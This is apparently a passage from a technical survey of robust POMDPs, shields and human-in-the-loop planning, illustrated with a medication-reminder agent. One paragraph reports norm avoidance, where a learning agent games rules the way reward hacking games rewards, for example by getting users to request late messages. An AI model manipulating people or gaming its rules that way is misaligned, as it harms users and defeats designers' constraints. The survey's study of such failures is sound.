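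In the medication example, suppose the designer knows only that the risk of a double dose per prompt lies between 0.001 and 0.031. The worst case is 0.031 for every policy. At that risk, two prompts would carry a 6.1% risk of a double dose, so the 5% limit allows only one prompt. With a known risk of 0.004, it allowed 12. Applying the limit separately to careful and careless users also allowed only one prompt. Neither approach needs an estimate of how many users are of each type.

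### Building the set

The simplest uncertainty sets give each unknown probability an interval. Suppose a prompt gets the user to take a forgotten dose with probability between 0.15 and 0.25, leads to a double dose with probability between 0.001 and 0.031, and otherwise has no effect. The set contains every combination of probabilities that fits these limits and adds up to 1. In *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024), each transition has either an interval of this kind or a probability of exactly zero. The designer must therefore decide which responses are possible. Widening the intervals will not add a response that the model leaves out, such as passing the pill to someone else.

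Interval sets are polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides and a finite number of corners. Each corner is one complete list of response probabilities, and every other member of the set is a weighted average of the corners. At any single step, expected reward changes linearly with the response probabilities, so some corner always gives the lowest value. An algorithm can therefore check only the corners instead of infinitely many members.

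Other sets contain every list of probabilities close to an estimated one. *Robust Constrained-MDPs* measures closeness by summing the absolute differences between the two lists. If the estimated risk of a double dose is 0.004 and this sum may be at most 0.002, the worst-case risk is 0.005, because raising one probability by 0.001 means lowering others by the same total. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) writes the true probabilities as values observed in past data plus unknown deviations, and considers deviations within an ellipsoid. An ellipsoid can rule out large errors in all the probabilities at once, whereas a separate interval for each probability usually allows them.

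If the set U is built from data by a method that captures the true user model with probability at least 1 − β, the policy meets the violation limit δ with confidence at least 1 − β. This is because, whenever U contains the true model, the true violation probability is at most the largest one in U, which is at most δ. The analogous result for rewards is an exercise in Grand-Clément (2026), *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. As with Lu and Yi's certificate, the agent may choose its policy after seeing the data. The confidence can also be higher than 1 − β, because a policy may be safe for the true user even when U does not contain that user's model.

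This confidence must apply to the whole set. If a user model has 20 unknown probabilities, each with its own 95% interval, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 intervals are correct is only 36%. Using 99.75% intervals gives at least 95% confidence overall, even if the errors are not independent, but these intervals are wider. A detailed user model therefore needs more data than a crude one to support the same guarantee.

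### The game against nature

Researchers often describe a robust POMDP as a game in which the agent chooses actions and an imaginary opponent, called nature, picks the transition probabilities from U to make the result as bad as possible. A policy that meets its limit against this opponent also meets it for any user, hostile or not, whose behaviour the rules of the game allow.

Those rules have to specify how often nature may choose. Under static uncertainty, it chooses once, before the first step; under dynamic uncertainty, it chooses at every step. In their study of robust POMDPs as games, Bovy and colleagues also define intermediate cases, in which nature can postpone a choice but must then stick to it. For instance, a town may move its drone detectors around before fixing their positions. A patient who tries several ways of storing pills before settling on one would be a similar case.

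The choice between static and dynamic uncertainty matters when part of the state is hidden, because the agent then usually needs memory. An agent that sees the full state can act optimally without memory, provided that nature can choose separately for every state and action. It then acts the same way each time it returns to a state, so nature gains nothing by changing its choice. An agent with memory may act differently on two visits to the same state, and nature can exploit this by changing its choice between them. In a small example from Bovy and colleagues, the agent can secure 66⅔ under static uncertainty but only 65½ under dynamic uncertainty.

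The order of moves can matter much more. In another of their examples, one unknown probability p affects the results of two actions. If nature moves after seeing the agent's action, it sets p to 0.1 after one action and 0.9 after the other, and the agent gets 30 whatever it does. If nature moves first, its best choice is 0.5, and the agent gets 150 by choosing between the actions at random. A patient's habits exist before the message arrives, so letting nature move first seems to model them better. A patient whose habits change in reaction to the kind of message is closer to the case where nature moves second.

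A robust POMDP with dynamic uncertainty is equivalent to a two-player game with hidden information if the set is a polytope and nature chooses separately for every state and action. Latha and colleagues proved this for goals such as avoiding a bad state forever, and *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) proved it for rewards. Known results about how hard such games are to solve therefore also apply to robust POMDPs.

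The translation for rewards preserves the whole distribution of outcomes, up to a fixed scaling, so it also covers risk measures other than the average. One is conditional value-at-risk, the average over a chosen worst fraction of runs. If 5% of courses contain ten double doses each and the rest contain none, the average over the worst 5% is 10. A designer can ask for a limit on this worst-fraction average for every user in the set.

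### Rectangular sets

An uncertainty set is rectangular if the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action. Rectangularity makes computation easier because the algorithm can solve many small problems instead of one large one, but it can also add users who do not exist to the set.

Suppose the reminder agent can send text or voice prompts, and there are two types of user. One type mishandles text, with a risk of 0.031 per text prompt and 0.001 per voice prompt. For the other type, these risks are swapped. The agent does not know which type its user is, and it plans to send one text prompt and one voice prompt.

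| User | Risk from the text prompt | Risk from the voice prompt | Risk from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishandles text | 0.031 | 0.001 | 3.2% |
| Mishandles voice | 0.001 | 0.031 | 3.2% |
| Worst case in a rectangular set | 0.031 | 0.031 | 6.1% |

Both real types are within the 5% limit. A rectangular set that contains them must also contain a user who mishandles both kinds of prompt, and the plan fails for that user. The verdict changes only because the set includes this extra user. If the designer has good reason to think that nobody mishandles both kinds, using a rectangular set discards that knowledge and the benefit of varying the prompts.

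The 3.2% figure also depends on static uncertainty. If a user could mishandle text on Monday and voice on Tuesday, the worst case would have the harmful type each day, and the risk would again be 6.1%. A dynamic set can therefore bring back the caution the designer hoped to avoid by linking the two risks.

A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, lets nature choose separately for each state but allows links between the actions within a state. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) uses s-rectangular sets for an agent that learns under constraints. In the reminder example, s-rectangularity would keep text and voice linked on any one day. But if the state includes the day, nature could still choose a different type for Tuesday, and the result would again be 6.1%.

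Grand-Clément gives an example in which one unknown number p determines what happens from two states. The worst p is 1 for one state and 0 for the other. An agent equally likely to start in either state could guarantee an average reward of only 0 if p could differ between them. Because p must be the same in both, the agent can guarantee 0.25.

### When experts disagree

A designer who consults several experts may end up with a few complete user models rather than a range for each parameter. An average of these models might not describe any real user. Bovy and colleagues' 2025 work on multi-environment POMDPs addresses this setting, using the protection of an endangered bird species as its motivating example. The set contains only the experts' models, and the true one stays fixed throughout, so a guarantee need not cover combinations of the worst parts of several models.

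When the hidden state includes which expert is correct, nature chooses only the initial probability of each expert. Bovy and colleagues call the resulting model an adversarial-belief POMDP.

For a fixed policy, nature's worst choice is to put all the probability on one expert. But the agent will choose its policy to suit the odds, so nature may do better by leaving the agent unsure. Suppose there are two plans with these expected rewards:

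| | If expert A is right | If expert B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Plan 2 | 4 | 8 |

If expert A is right with probability b, plan 1 is worth 2 + 8b and plan 2 is worth 8 − 4b. The value of the better plan is lowest at b = ½, where both are worth 6. The agent can guarantee the same 6 on average, whichever expert is right, by choosing plan 1 with probability ⅓ and plan 2 with probability ⅔. Always using plan 2 would guarantee only 4.

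The general method works the same way. Each plan has a list of values, one for each possible starting state. A linear program finds the starting belief at which the best plan is worth least, and the dual of this program gives the probabilities with which the agent should choose each plan.

Choosing at random can also increase the number of prompts allowed in the text-and-voice example. A fixed plan can include at most two prompts under the 5% limit, because two texts and one voice prompt carry a 6.2% risk for users who mishandle text. If a coin toss decides whether the third prompt is text or voice, each type of user has a 6.2% risk after one result and a 3.3% risk after the other. The average is 4.7%, so three prompts meet the limit. This is legitimate if the limit applies to the risk averaged over the coin toss, but after the toss, one type of user has a risk above 5%. Grand-Clément notes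 that random policies may be difficult to explain in healthcare, and this one would be especially hard to explain.

Listing every plan is possible only for tiny problems. Bovy and colleagues therefore adapt heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), a standard algorithm that keeps an upper and a lower bound on the best value at each belief. HSVI searches forward from a starting belief and updates the bounds as it goes. It favours actions that look best under the upper bound, and observations that lead to beliefs where the two bounds are far apart.

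The adapted version, AB-HSVI, repeats three steps:

1. Find the starting belief that is worst for the agent according to the current lower bound.
2. Search from that belief and update both bounds.
3. Find the worst starting belief again, and stop if the bounds there are close enough.

Ordinary HSVI would narrow the gap between its upper and lower bounds only for the belief it started from. Its lower bound would still be valid for other beliefs, but it might be much too low.

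In the experiments, this worked for small problems. With three states, three actions and three experts, the bird problem took about a minute when the experts disagreed only about transitions, and 34 minutes when they also disagreed about observations. With four states, the algorithm did not finish within an hour for any type of disagreement. Disagreements about transitions were usually harder to handle than disagreements about observations. User models involve the harder type, because the response probabilities are part of the transition function T.

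The other benchmark was RockSample, in which a rover looks for valuable rocks. Compared with solving each model separately, finding a robust policy took about twice as long with two models, 18 times as long with three and 65 times as long with four. But the robust policy earned nearly as much reward as policies designed for the individual models, and far more than a policy designed for the wrong one.

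These experiments maximised reward without a separate limit on violations. For a course of fixed length, one can assign a reward of 1 if no violation occurs and 0 otherwise. The robust value is then the highest safety probability that any policy can guarantee for all the experts' models. But if safety is the only objective, the best policy is to send no prompts.

The definition of an adversarial-belief POMDP also allows narrower sets of starting beliefs. Suppose the operator of the reminder service is confident that between 5% and 15% of users are careless. The worst case is 15%, for which the 5% risk limit allows 10 prompts, compared with 14 when exactly 10% are careless and one when the share could be anything. But this guarantee again applies to the population as a whole, and a careless user who receives 10 prompts has a 27% risk.

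### Thousands of possible models

A few uncertain features can produce a very large family of models. Ten habits that may each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations. Galesloot and colleagues call a finite family of this kind a hidden-model POMDP, which is essentially another name for a multi-environment POMDP. To handle large families, they restrict the agent to finite-state controllers.

A finite-state controller has a fixed number of memory nodes. At each step, the current node and the latest observation determine the probabilities of each action and each next node. A reminder agent might have one node for "no sign of confusion so far" and another for "the user seemed confused". Once the controller is fixed, the agent has no choices left, so each user model becomes a random process over pairs of state and node. A program can calculate the expected reward or the probability of a violation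 for that process without a list of beliefs.

The algorithm of Galesloot and colleagues, RFPG, alternates between improving the controller and finding the model that is worst for it:

1. Start with some controller.
2. Find the model in the family under which it performs worst.
3. Adjust the controller's probabilities in small steps to improve its performance under that model.
4. Return to step 2 until time runs out, then keep the controller with the best worst-case performance so far.

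A given action in a given state has the same effect in many models of a family. RFPG processes those models together wherever the effect is the same, because evaluating each model in turn would make step 2 very slow. This let it handle a benchmark with about 131,000 models.

Improving the controller for one model can make it worse for another, so progress is uneven, and RFPG is not guaranteed to find the best controller. It may return one that earns less reward, but the value it reports for that controller is still a valid lower bound for every model in the family.

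On the benchmark with 131,000 models, the best competing method's worst-case value was 36% below RFPG's. In a version of the obstacle problem with 12,000 models, RFPG guaranteed an expected reward of −206, compared with −230 for the best competitor. When RFPG trained on only ten of the models, it guaranteed −220. On a benchmark with 1,600 models, however, training on ten of them gave a better average result than training on the whole family in the hour available.

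RFPG slows down when each model has many states. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Lexpop, which trains a neural network with memory on simulated runs and then constructs a small controller that imitates the network. Lexpop next searches the family for the model that is worst for the controller and adds it to the training set for the next round. The guarantee applies to the controller, whose behaviour the program can calculate exactly, and not to the network.

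The table gives typical worst-case values over ten one-hour runs. Lexpop used the newer of its two methods for constructing controllers. Higher values are better, and each benchmark has its own scale.

| Benchmark | States per model | Models | RFPG | Lexpop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299 | 295 |
| Obstacles | 380 | 12,000 | −205 | −218 |
| Drone | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
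| Moving obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2,114 | −87 |

RFPG performed better on the small models and Lexpop on the large ones. Part of the difference on the drone and moving-obstacles benchmarks arose because Hudák and colleagues could only run RFPG there with single-node controllers, which have no memory. Lexpop's controllers were also small, with about three to ten nodes. On some problems they performed noticeably worse than the networks they imitated, because so few nodes could not store everything the networks used.

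Both papers report that searching for the worst model matters most when the family is large. Training on randomly chosen models gave unstable results and worse guarantees. This suggests that testing an agent on a random sample of simulated people may miss the kind of person it works worst for.

### How much caution is too much

Robust guarantees have a reputation for excessive caution, and the fall from 12 prompts to one shows why. Even if only one user in a thousand has a risk of 0.031, everyone else loses most of their prompts to protect that person. A robust constraint counts every user model in the set fully, however rare that user is, so a designer who adds implausible users to be safe can make the agent useless.

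Shaping the set to fit the real users more closely removes some of this caution. In the text-and-voice example, a set containing only the two real types allows two prompts instead of one. Such sets are harder to compute with, and Grand-Clément proves that for general sets, even finding the worst case for a given policy can be intractable.

An agent that can learn benefits when uncertainty is static, meaning that the unknown responses stay fixed. Grand-Clément describes an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the agent doesn't know which is which until it has tried one. After that, it can choose correctly every time. If a reward one step later counts for 90% as much as a reward now, this policy guarantees a return of 4.29, compared with 2.37 for the best policy that ignores the past. If the actions' effects could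 swap at every visit, a trial wouldn't show which action to choose next. An agent that treats users as static can use what it learns about them, but it loses its guarantee if they change.

More data can also shrink the set. Suppose all users have the same unknown risk, successive prompts are independent, and double doses follow 0.4% of the prompts on record. The designer uses the highest risk that is consistent with the record at 95% confidence:

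| Prompts on record | Double doses | Upper bound on the risk | Prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.0091 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 0.0052 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 400 | 0.0043 | 11 |

The number allowed approaches the 12 that the agent could send if it knew the risk exactly, but only because all users share the same unknown risk. If the interval from 0.001 to 0.031 exists because people differ, a hundred thousand records from other people will not narrow it for a new patient. Only evidence about that patient can narrow it. Whether the patient lies in the set at all is a separate empirical question.

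A designer who doesn't know how wide the set should be can start from the policy and find how much error it tolerates. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) does this for errors in the observation model. Enlarging the set can never improve the worst case, so the paper's algorithm can find the largest error at which the policy still meets its target by repeatedly halving the range of possible answers. It handles static and dynamic errors in problems with tens of thousands of states.

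The same question is simple to answer for the reminder agent's risk per prompt. A plan with 12 prompts meets the 5% limit only if the risk is at most 0.0043, barely above the estimate of 0.004. The maximum risk is 0.0051 for a plan with 10 prompts, 0.0102 for five, and 0.05 for one. A doctor may find it easier to judge whether any patient could have a risk above 1% than to supply an interval without a starting point.

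Sending even one prompt breaks the limit if its risk of causing a double dose is above 0.05. If the agent has only one kind of prompt and the set includes a user whose risk is above 0.05, the only policy that passes is to send nothing. The same is true with more kinds of prompt if the set is rectangular and the worst risk of each kind is above 0.05. An agent that knows nothing about its users must therefore send nothing, because its set includes every probability from 0 to 1. Under the assumptions of the data table, a record of 59 prompts without a double dose would bring the upper bound below 0.05 at 95% confidence. But an agent that had to justify every prompt by its own record could never send the first one, so the record of those 59 prompts would have to come from somewhere else.

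## Allowing only actions that are safe whatever the user does

Some prompts can be judged safe without any record of how people have responded before. For example, if a person who has not yet taken today's pill cannot take two in response to one reminder, then reminding that person is safe however often they respond to reminders.

A designer can build a whole guarantee this way from a list of possible responses, without knowing their probabilities. This helps when the environment includes a person. A nurse may not know how often patients put a pill aside for later, but may know that some do. The guarantee covers both careful and careless users, and it still holds if a user's habits change from day to day, as long as every response is on the list. It has no risk budget to use up, so the agent can repeat a safe action for as long as treatment lasts. It also holds from an untrained agent's first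 action, so the agent doesn't have to learn which actions are dangerous by trying them.

### Tracking what is possible

The agent needs to know only which states are possible. This set is the support of the belief, meaning all the states to which the belief gives a probability above zero. If B is the current support, then after action a and observation o the new support is

B′ = { s′ : T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B, and O(s′, a, o) > 0 }

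A support is winning if some policy starting from it is certain to avoid violations. The winning region is the set of all winning supports. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) uses the fact that two beliefs with the same support are either both winning or both losing. An agent that is 99% sure the pill is still in the box is therefore treated the same as one that is 1% sure.

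One way to find the winning region is to remove everything that does not belong in it:

1. Start with all the supports that contain no violation.
2. Remove every support from which each available action might lead to something already removed.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass removes nothing.

At every remaining support, the agent has at least one action that can lead only to remaining supports. A shield allows all such actions and blocks the rest.

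### A shield for one day of reminders

Suppose the agent can instantly check, at any time, whether today's pill is still in the pill box. The person may take the pill unprompted at any hour. A reminder can cause a double dose only if the person has already taken the pill. Each hour, the agent can wait, send a reminder now, or schedule one for three hours later, which it cannot cancel.

The first pass removes every situation in which a scheduled reminder will go out in one hour. Even if the pill is still in the box, the person may take it within that hour, and the reminder may then cause a double dose. The second pass removes the situations in which a reminder will go out in two hours, because they all lead to the ones just removed. The third pass removes nothing. If no reminder is scheduled, the agent can always wait, so these situations are winning. The shield is then:

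| What the agent knows about today's pill | Wait | Check the box | Remind now | Schedule a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not taken | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Possibly taken | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Taken | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |

Scheduling is blocked although its harm lies three hours away. A filter that looked only one step ahead would have let it through.

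An agent can learn by trial and error behind this shield. After an hour of waiting, it may estimate that sending a reminder is best. The shield blocks that action, so the agent must choose between waiting and checking. If it checks and the pill is still there, the shield allows the reminder. The agent still has to learn from rewards when a check is worthwhile, but however well or badly it learns, its actions cannot lead to a double dose in this model.

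The number of supports can grow exponentially with the number of states, so Junges and colleagues compute the region in the opposite direction. Their program starts from situations in which the agent has already reached its goal and adds others from which it can find a simple winning policy. Every intermediate region is usable, but enlarging it lets the shield block fewer actions. In a maze with 65 states, the program found a first winning policy in under a second, with a region of about 4.5 billion supports. After 30 seconds, the region was more than 80,000 times larger.

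### Promising that something good will happen

An agent could avoid every double dose by always waiting, so Junges and colleagues also require almost-sure reachability, which means that the agent must reach a goal state with probability 1 and enter a forbidden state with probability 0. The goal must therefore remain reachable from every support in the region without leaving the region. The shield cannot push the agent towards the goal, but an agent that keeps trying every allowed action, as one that chooses partly at random does, eventually reaches it.

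To guarantee that the agent avoids violations, the list of possible responses must include everything the user might really do. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) show in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that the list may also include responses that never happen, which only make the shield more cautious. The list must be exact to guarantee that the agent also reaches its goal, because the proof might otherwise rely on a helpful response that never happens.

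A guarantee of eventual success is also of little use to a patient. If each day's reminder works with probability 0.1, there is a 4% chance that none has worked after 30 days. The proof relies on the probabilities being fixed, though it does not use their values. Suppose a person tires of reminders and responds to the first with probability 1/4, to the second with probability 1/9, to the third with probability 1/16, and so on. Each reminder could work, but the chance that none ever does is ¾ × 8⁄9 × 15⁄16 × …, which equals one half. A fixed lower limit on the response probability, however small, would repair the proof, but this is another assumption about probabilities.

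### What shielded agents learn

Carr and colleagues trained agents on six grid problems, such as crossing a maze of traps from an unknown starting point or reaching an exit while evading a faster robot. The table gives the average number of violations for one standard learning algorithm over 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
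|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

The zeros are what the theorem predicts when the shield's list of possible transitions matches the simulator. They show that the method works as designed, but not whether anyone could write such a list for a person.

The third row shows a more surprising result: an agent trained behind a shield had not learned to be safe, because it had never experienced what the shield was preventing. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) reports the same result in small grid worlds where the agent could see its full state. The shielded agent never took a forbidden action in training, but the probability that its policy would meet the requirement without the shield fell below 0.2 on average. An operator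 who removes the shield after training therefore loses the guarantee. Carr and colleagues got much better, though still imperfect, results by phasing the shield out gradually.

Shields also often helped the agents learn. In the maze, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded one reached the exit after about 47. In the evasion problem, the shield made little difference to performance, because many of the moves it blocked very rarely led to a collision when agents without a shield made them.

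### Rules about the agent's own conduct

A compliance officer may care more about what the agent does than about what the patient does next. Deontic logic, the logic of norms, sorts rules for the agent's actions into obligations, prohibitions and permissions. "Never send a message after 10 p.m." is a prohibition. "Tell the family about a missed dose on the day you notice it" is an obligation. "You may message late if the person has asked for it" is a permission that makes an exception to the prohibition. As with the limit of one prompt a day, the agent can follow all three without a user model.

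The designer still has to consider what the user might do, because the user's actions can bring the rules into conflict. If the agent first notices a missed dose at 10:30 p.m., it must either message the family late or fail to tell them that day. The removal procedure can find this conflict if it treats breaking a rule as a violation. It might then leave only policies that check the box by 9 p.m. Once no such conflict remains, the guarantee holds for every user.

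Rules about effects on the world are different because an agent may be unable to guarantee that it follows them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example of a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high wind and ought to avoid a playground. Each move has a 70% chance of going as intended, and no policy can avoid the playground with probability above 0.998. Since the drone could not meet an obligation to avoid it with certainty, they require a probability of at least 0.75 and say that in practice a risk analysis should determine the number.

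In their logic, an agent ought to ensure something if every reward-maximising policy ensures it. To check this, their program computes the best policy, deletes every action that the policy does not use, and calculates the probability of the required event under the remaining actions. This tests whether the designer's reward leads the agent to meet the designer's obligation. The drone's reward does not lead it to avoid the playground, because the shortest route crosses it. A second program then adjusts the policy, raising the probability of avoiding the playground when it is below 0.75 and raising the reward otherwise. The resulting policy earns almost 120, compared with 142 without the obligation.

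Both programs need the probability of every transition, as does the method in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025). The paper's motivating example is a home-care robot that reminds a person to take medication, helps with the shower and makes breakfast. It should give the medication after breakfast every day except on fasting days, but it may let the person linger over coffee. The robot controls the order of its own tasks, but proving that the person has eaten before taking the pill would require knowing how the person responds. Makarova and Abbas test the method on two models, with four and six states, neither of which includes a person.

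The method starts from a policy whose probability of success meets the required limit, then improves its reward one state at a time. It accepts a new action only if the probability of success from that state does not fall below the limit. Makarova and Abbas claim that every update therefore keeps the whole policy within the limit, but this seems to overlook the risk of failing before reaching the state. Suppose the limit is 0.85, and the robot has a 90% chance of reaching a room from which it is sure to succeed. In that room, the method would accept a better-rewarded action with an 85% chance of success. The probability of success from the start would then be 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77. A final check from the starting state would catch the error.

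Logics of obligation can express duties that begin when another duty has been broken, which chance constraints leave out. In an example from Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, an agent ought to keep the medicine cabinet full, and if the cabinet is not full, the agent ought to see that someone places an order next. Likewise, a reminder agent could have a duty to stop prompting and alert a nurse after a double dose. A model that ends at the first violation does not specify what the agent should do then.

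### When every useful action can go wrong

The original medication example has no reliable pill box, so any prompt might lead to a double dose. The shield therefore blocks every prompt, however small the risk. If the designer adds the goal that a forgetful person must eventually get a reminder, no winning policy exists. Learning this before deployment is useful, but it doesn't help the patient.

Most messages that are useful to a person could also prompt a bad response. The person may misread the message, act on it twice, or do the opposite out of irritation. A designer can be certain that an action is safe mainly when the design makes bad responses physically or logically impossible, as the pill box was supposed to do.

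A shield can also fail because its list of possible user responses is incomplete. Suppose the list assumes that the person takes pills only from the pill box, but the person takes today's pill from an old bottle in the kitchen. The box still shows a pill inside, so the agent concludes that the person has not taken one, the shield allows a reminder, and the person takes a second pill. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), who build shields for larger models out of smaller ones in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, likewise warn that a shielded agent may violate its requirement if the list of possible transitions is wrong.

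The agent can detect some gaps in the list. If it observes something that no listed response could have produced, such as a pill reappearing in the box, the updated support is empty, and the agent can fall back on silence. It can't detect the old bottle in the kitchen this way, because the bottle leads to no observation that contradicts the list.

The list of possible responses could come from data instead. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, 2022) builds shields from a learned model, without assuming that the designer knows the possible transitions in advance. But a rare response may be missing from the data. If its probability is one in a thousand, it has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 independent records, and a shield built from those records would treat it as impossible. The designer can add every response anyone can think of, but each addition may block more actions,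 and the old bottle alone would block every reminder.

Rules about conduct avoid this problem, but an agent can follow them all and still cause a double dose, as with the old bottle. A learning agent may also find ways around the rules. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing what the designer wanted. For example, if a rule against late messages makes an exception for people who have asked for them, and late messages raise the agent's reward, the agent may learn to get people to ask.

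### Defaults, reversible actions and margins

When doing nothing is harmless, a shielded reminder agent always has a safe action because it can stay silent. In the worst case, the person is no worse off than without the agent. But if a medicine is dangerous to miss, the designer would have to count a missed dose as a violation too. Silence may then lead to a missed dose, and a reminder may lead to the original violation, so the agent can't guarantee safety even at the start.

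Another reply is to give the agent actions it can take back. If it could cancel a scheduled reminder, scheduling would no longer be a trap, and the shield would allow it. The reminder would still never go out, because the person might take the pill in the last hour. Reversibility helps when the agent can undo the action after seeing the response and before the harm. For example, it can cancel a refill order that the pharmacy holds for a day, but it cannot undo a swallowed pill. A dispenser that locks after one opening a day instead removes the second dose from the possible responses, provided there are no pills elsewhere.

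When a medicine has a safety margin, a simple counter that limits reminders can guarantee a safe outcome without using response probabilities. Suppose that two doses in one day are harmless but three are not, that a person takes at most one dose a day unprompted, and that each reminder leads to at most one more. If the violation is a third dose in a day, one reminder a day is safe for every user, however careless, and the agent can send 30 in a 30-day course. A second reminder on the same day would break the guarantee, since the person might then take three doses. The proof depends on a fact about the medicine and on two limits to what a person will do, which a pharmacist and a nurse can judge. For a medicine with no such margin, the agent has to rule out the second dose in some other way before it sends even one reminder.

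## Learning about the user while asking for help

Without help, a reminder agent could learn whether a patient is careful or careless only by risking a double dose. A nurse who has cared for the patient for a week may already know. If the agent can consult her, it does not have to decide which kind of user it has before treatment begins. It can start with very few prompts, revise its belief as the patient responds, and hand a decision to the nurse when it is unsure and a mistake would be serious.

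The strongest argument for learning about the user while asking for help is that the user's type greatly affects how many prompts the agent may send. Under a 5% limit for each type of user, an agent may send 51 prompts to a user it knows to be careful, but only one if it cannot tell the types apart. An agent that learns about its own user can recover much of this difference without relying on the average user or treating every user as the worst type. A helper can also notice things that the designers did not list, such as an old bottle of pills in the kitchen.

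### A wheelchair that asks before it moves

Early work on this idea concerned spoken dialogue. In *Spoken Language Interaction with Model Uncertainty*, Doshi (now Doshi-Velez) and Roy (2008) describe a robotic wheelchair that must work out where its user wants to go. The speech recogniser may report "coffee machine" when the user said "copy machine". The wheelchair can ask a clarifying question for a small penalty, or drive off and risk a large one for going to the wrong place.

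How often an agent should ask for help depends on the user. People use different words for the same place, and some mind being taken to the wrong place more than being asked repeated questions. An agent that learned this by ordinary trial and error would have to make that mistake to find out how much people dislike it. Doshi and Roy's *Learning User Models with Limited Reinforcement* describes a small set of tests in which asking users to rate each action with a number also worked poorly, because it was often hard to explain to them which ratings would lead to the behaviour they wanted.

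Doshi and Roy therefore added the meta-query, a question about what the agent should do. The wheelchair says how sure it is of the destination and asks whether to go there. A cautious user might say yes if the wheelchair says the user "definitely" wants to go to the printer, but no if it says the user "may" want to. The agent learns the user's tolerance for mistakes from the answer, without making a wrong trip.

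### When a question is worth its cost

With Pineau, they turned this into a general rule. The agent keeps a belief over possible models, as described earlier, and calculates how much it expects to lose by taking each action without knowing which model is true:

expected loss(a) = Σₘ p(m) × [Q(m, best action under m) − Q(m, a)]

Here p(m) is the probability of model m, and Q(m, a) is the expected total reward if m is true and the agent takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards. The agent finds the action with the smallest expected loss and asks a question if that loss is greater than the penalty for asking.

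Suppose, as before, that a prompt rescues 0.2 forgotten doses on average and a rescued dose is worth 1. Let each double dose cost 40. A prompt is then worth 0.2 − 0.001 × 40 = 0.16 for a careful user and 0.2 − 0.031 × 40 = −1.04 for a careless one. Silence is worth 0. With a 10% chance that the user is careless, the expected losses are:

| Action | Loss if careful | Loss if careless | Expected loss |
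|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0 | 1.04 | 0.104 |
| Stay silent | 0.16 | 0 | 0.144 |

The agent asks the nurse if the penalty for a question is 0.05, but at 0.11 it prompts every new user without asking, and careless users bear the risk. Like any penalty-based rule, this one limits expected loss but not the probability of a double dose.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues do prove a lower bound on the agent's expected reward. They allow for a probability δ, at each step, that the agent underestimates its risk and ends up receiving the lowest possible reward, R_min, for ever. If V* is the value of the best policy, ξ the cost of a question and γ the discount factor, the agent's expected reward is at least

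η × (V* − ξ ÷ (1 − γ)) + (1 − η) × R_min ÷ (1 − γ), where η = (1 − δ)(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ(1 − δ))

A small error rate at each step, δ, can weaken the guarantee considerably. With a discount factor of 0.95 and δ = 1%, η is 0.83, so the worst outcome has a weight of 17% in the bound. With δ = 0.1%, its weight is 2%. The calculation also relies on a sample of models, and in one test problem the program used 200 when the theory required more than 3,000.

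In simulation, asking helped. The table gives the average shortfall from the best possible reward, so smaller numbers are better.

| Problem | Learning with questions | Learning without questions | No learning | Number of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 33.3 | 50.7 | 46.5 | 2 |
| Shuttle | 2.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8 |
| Gridworld | 21.4 | 102 | 33.1 | 26 |
| Hallway | 0.08 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 57 |

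Learning without questions was sometimes worse than not learning at all. The Hallway problem was too large to learn from scratch, and after 50 repetitions the agent was still asking questions at nearly every step. For the result in the table, the agent was given in advance which states could follow which. In all these tests, a program with access to the true model answered the questions.

### Noticing that a prediction has failed

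An agent may also need to recognise that none of its models fits the person in front of it. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, address this for a small drone that flies through a room where someone is walking. The drone's model assumes that people tend to take the shortest route to their goal:

Pr(step u) is proportional to exp(β × Q(u))

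Here Q(u) is higher for steps that lead more directly to the goal. The number β is usually called the rationality coefficient. At β = 0, the person steps in a random direction, and at very high values they always take the best step. Fisac and colleagues treat β as a measure of how well the model fits. A person who walks around a spill that the drone has not detected is perfectly rational, but the model no longer predicts their movements.

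The drone assigns probabilities to about ten values of β and updates them as the person moves. In a simplified case, β is either 0.05 or 10, with equal probability. The person's goal is 5 metres away, and they can step one metre straight ahead or one metre sideways. A sideways step has a value about 1.1 lower, so its probability is 0.49 if β is 0.05 and about 0.00002 if β is 10. A single sideways step raises the probability of the low β to more than 99.99%, while a step straight ahead raises the probability of the high β only to 66%. The drone's confidence therefore falls quickly and recovers slowly. As it falls, the drone's forecast spreads over more of the room and the drone keeps further from the person, although a very wide forecast may leave it no path to its own goal.

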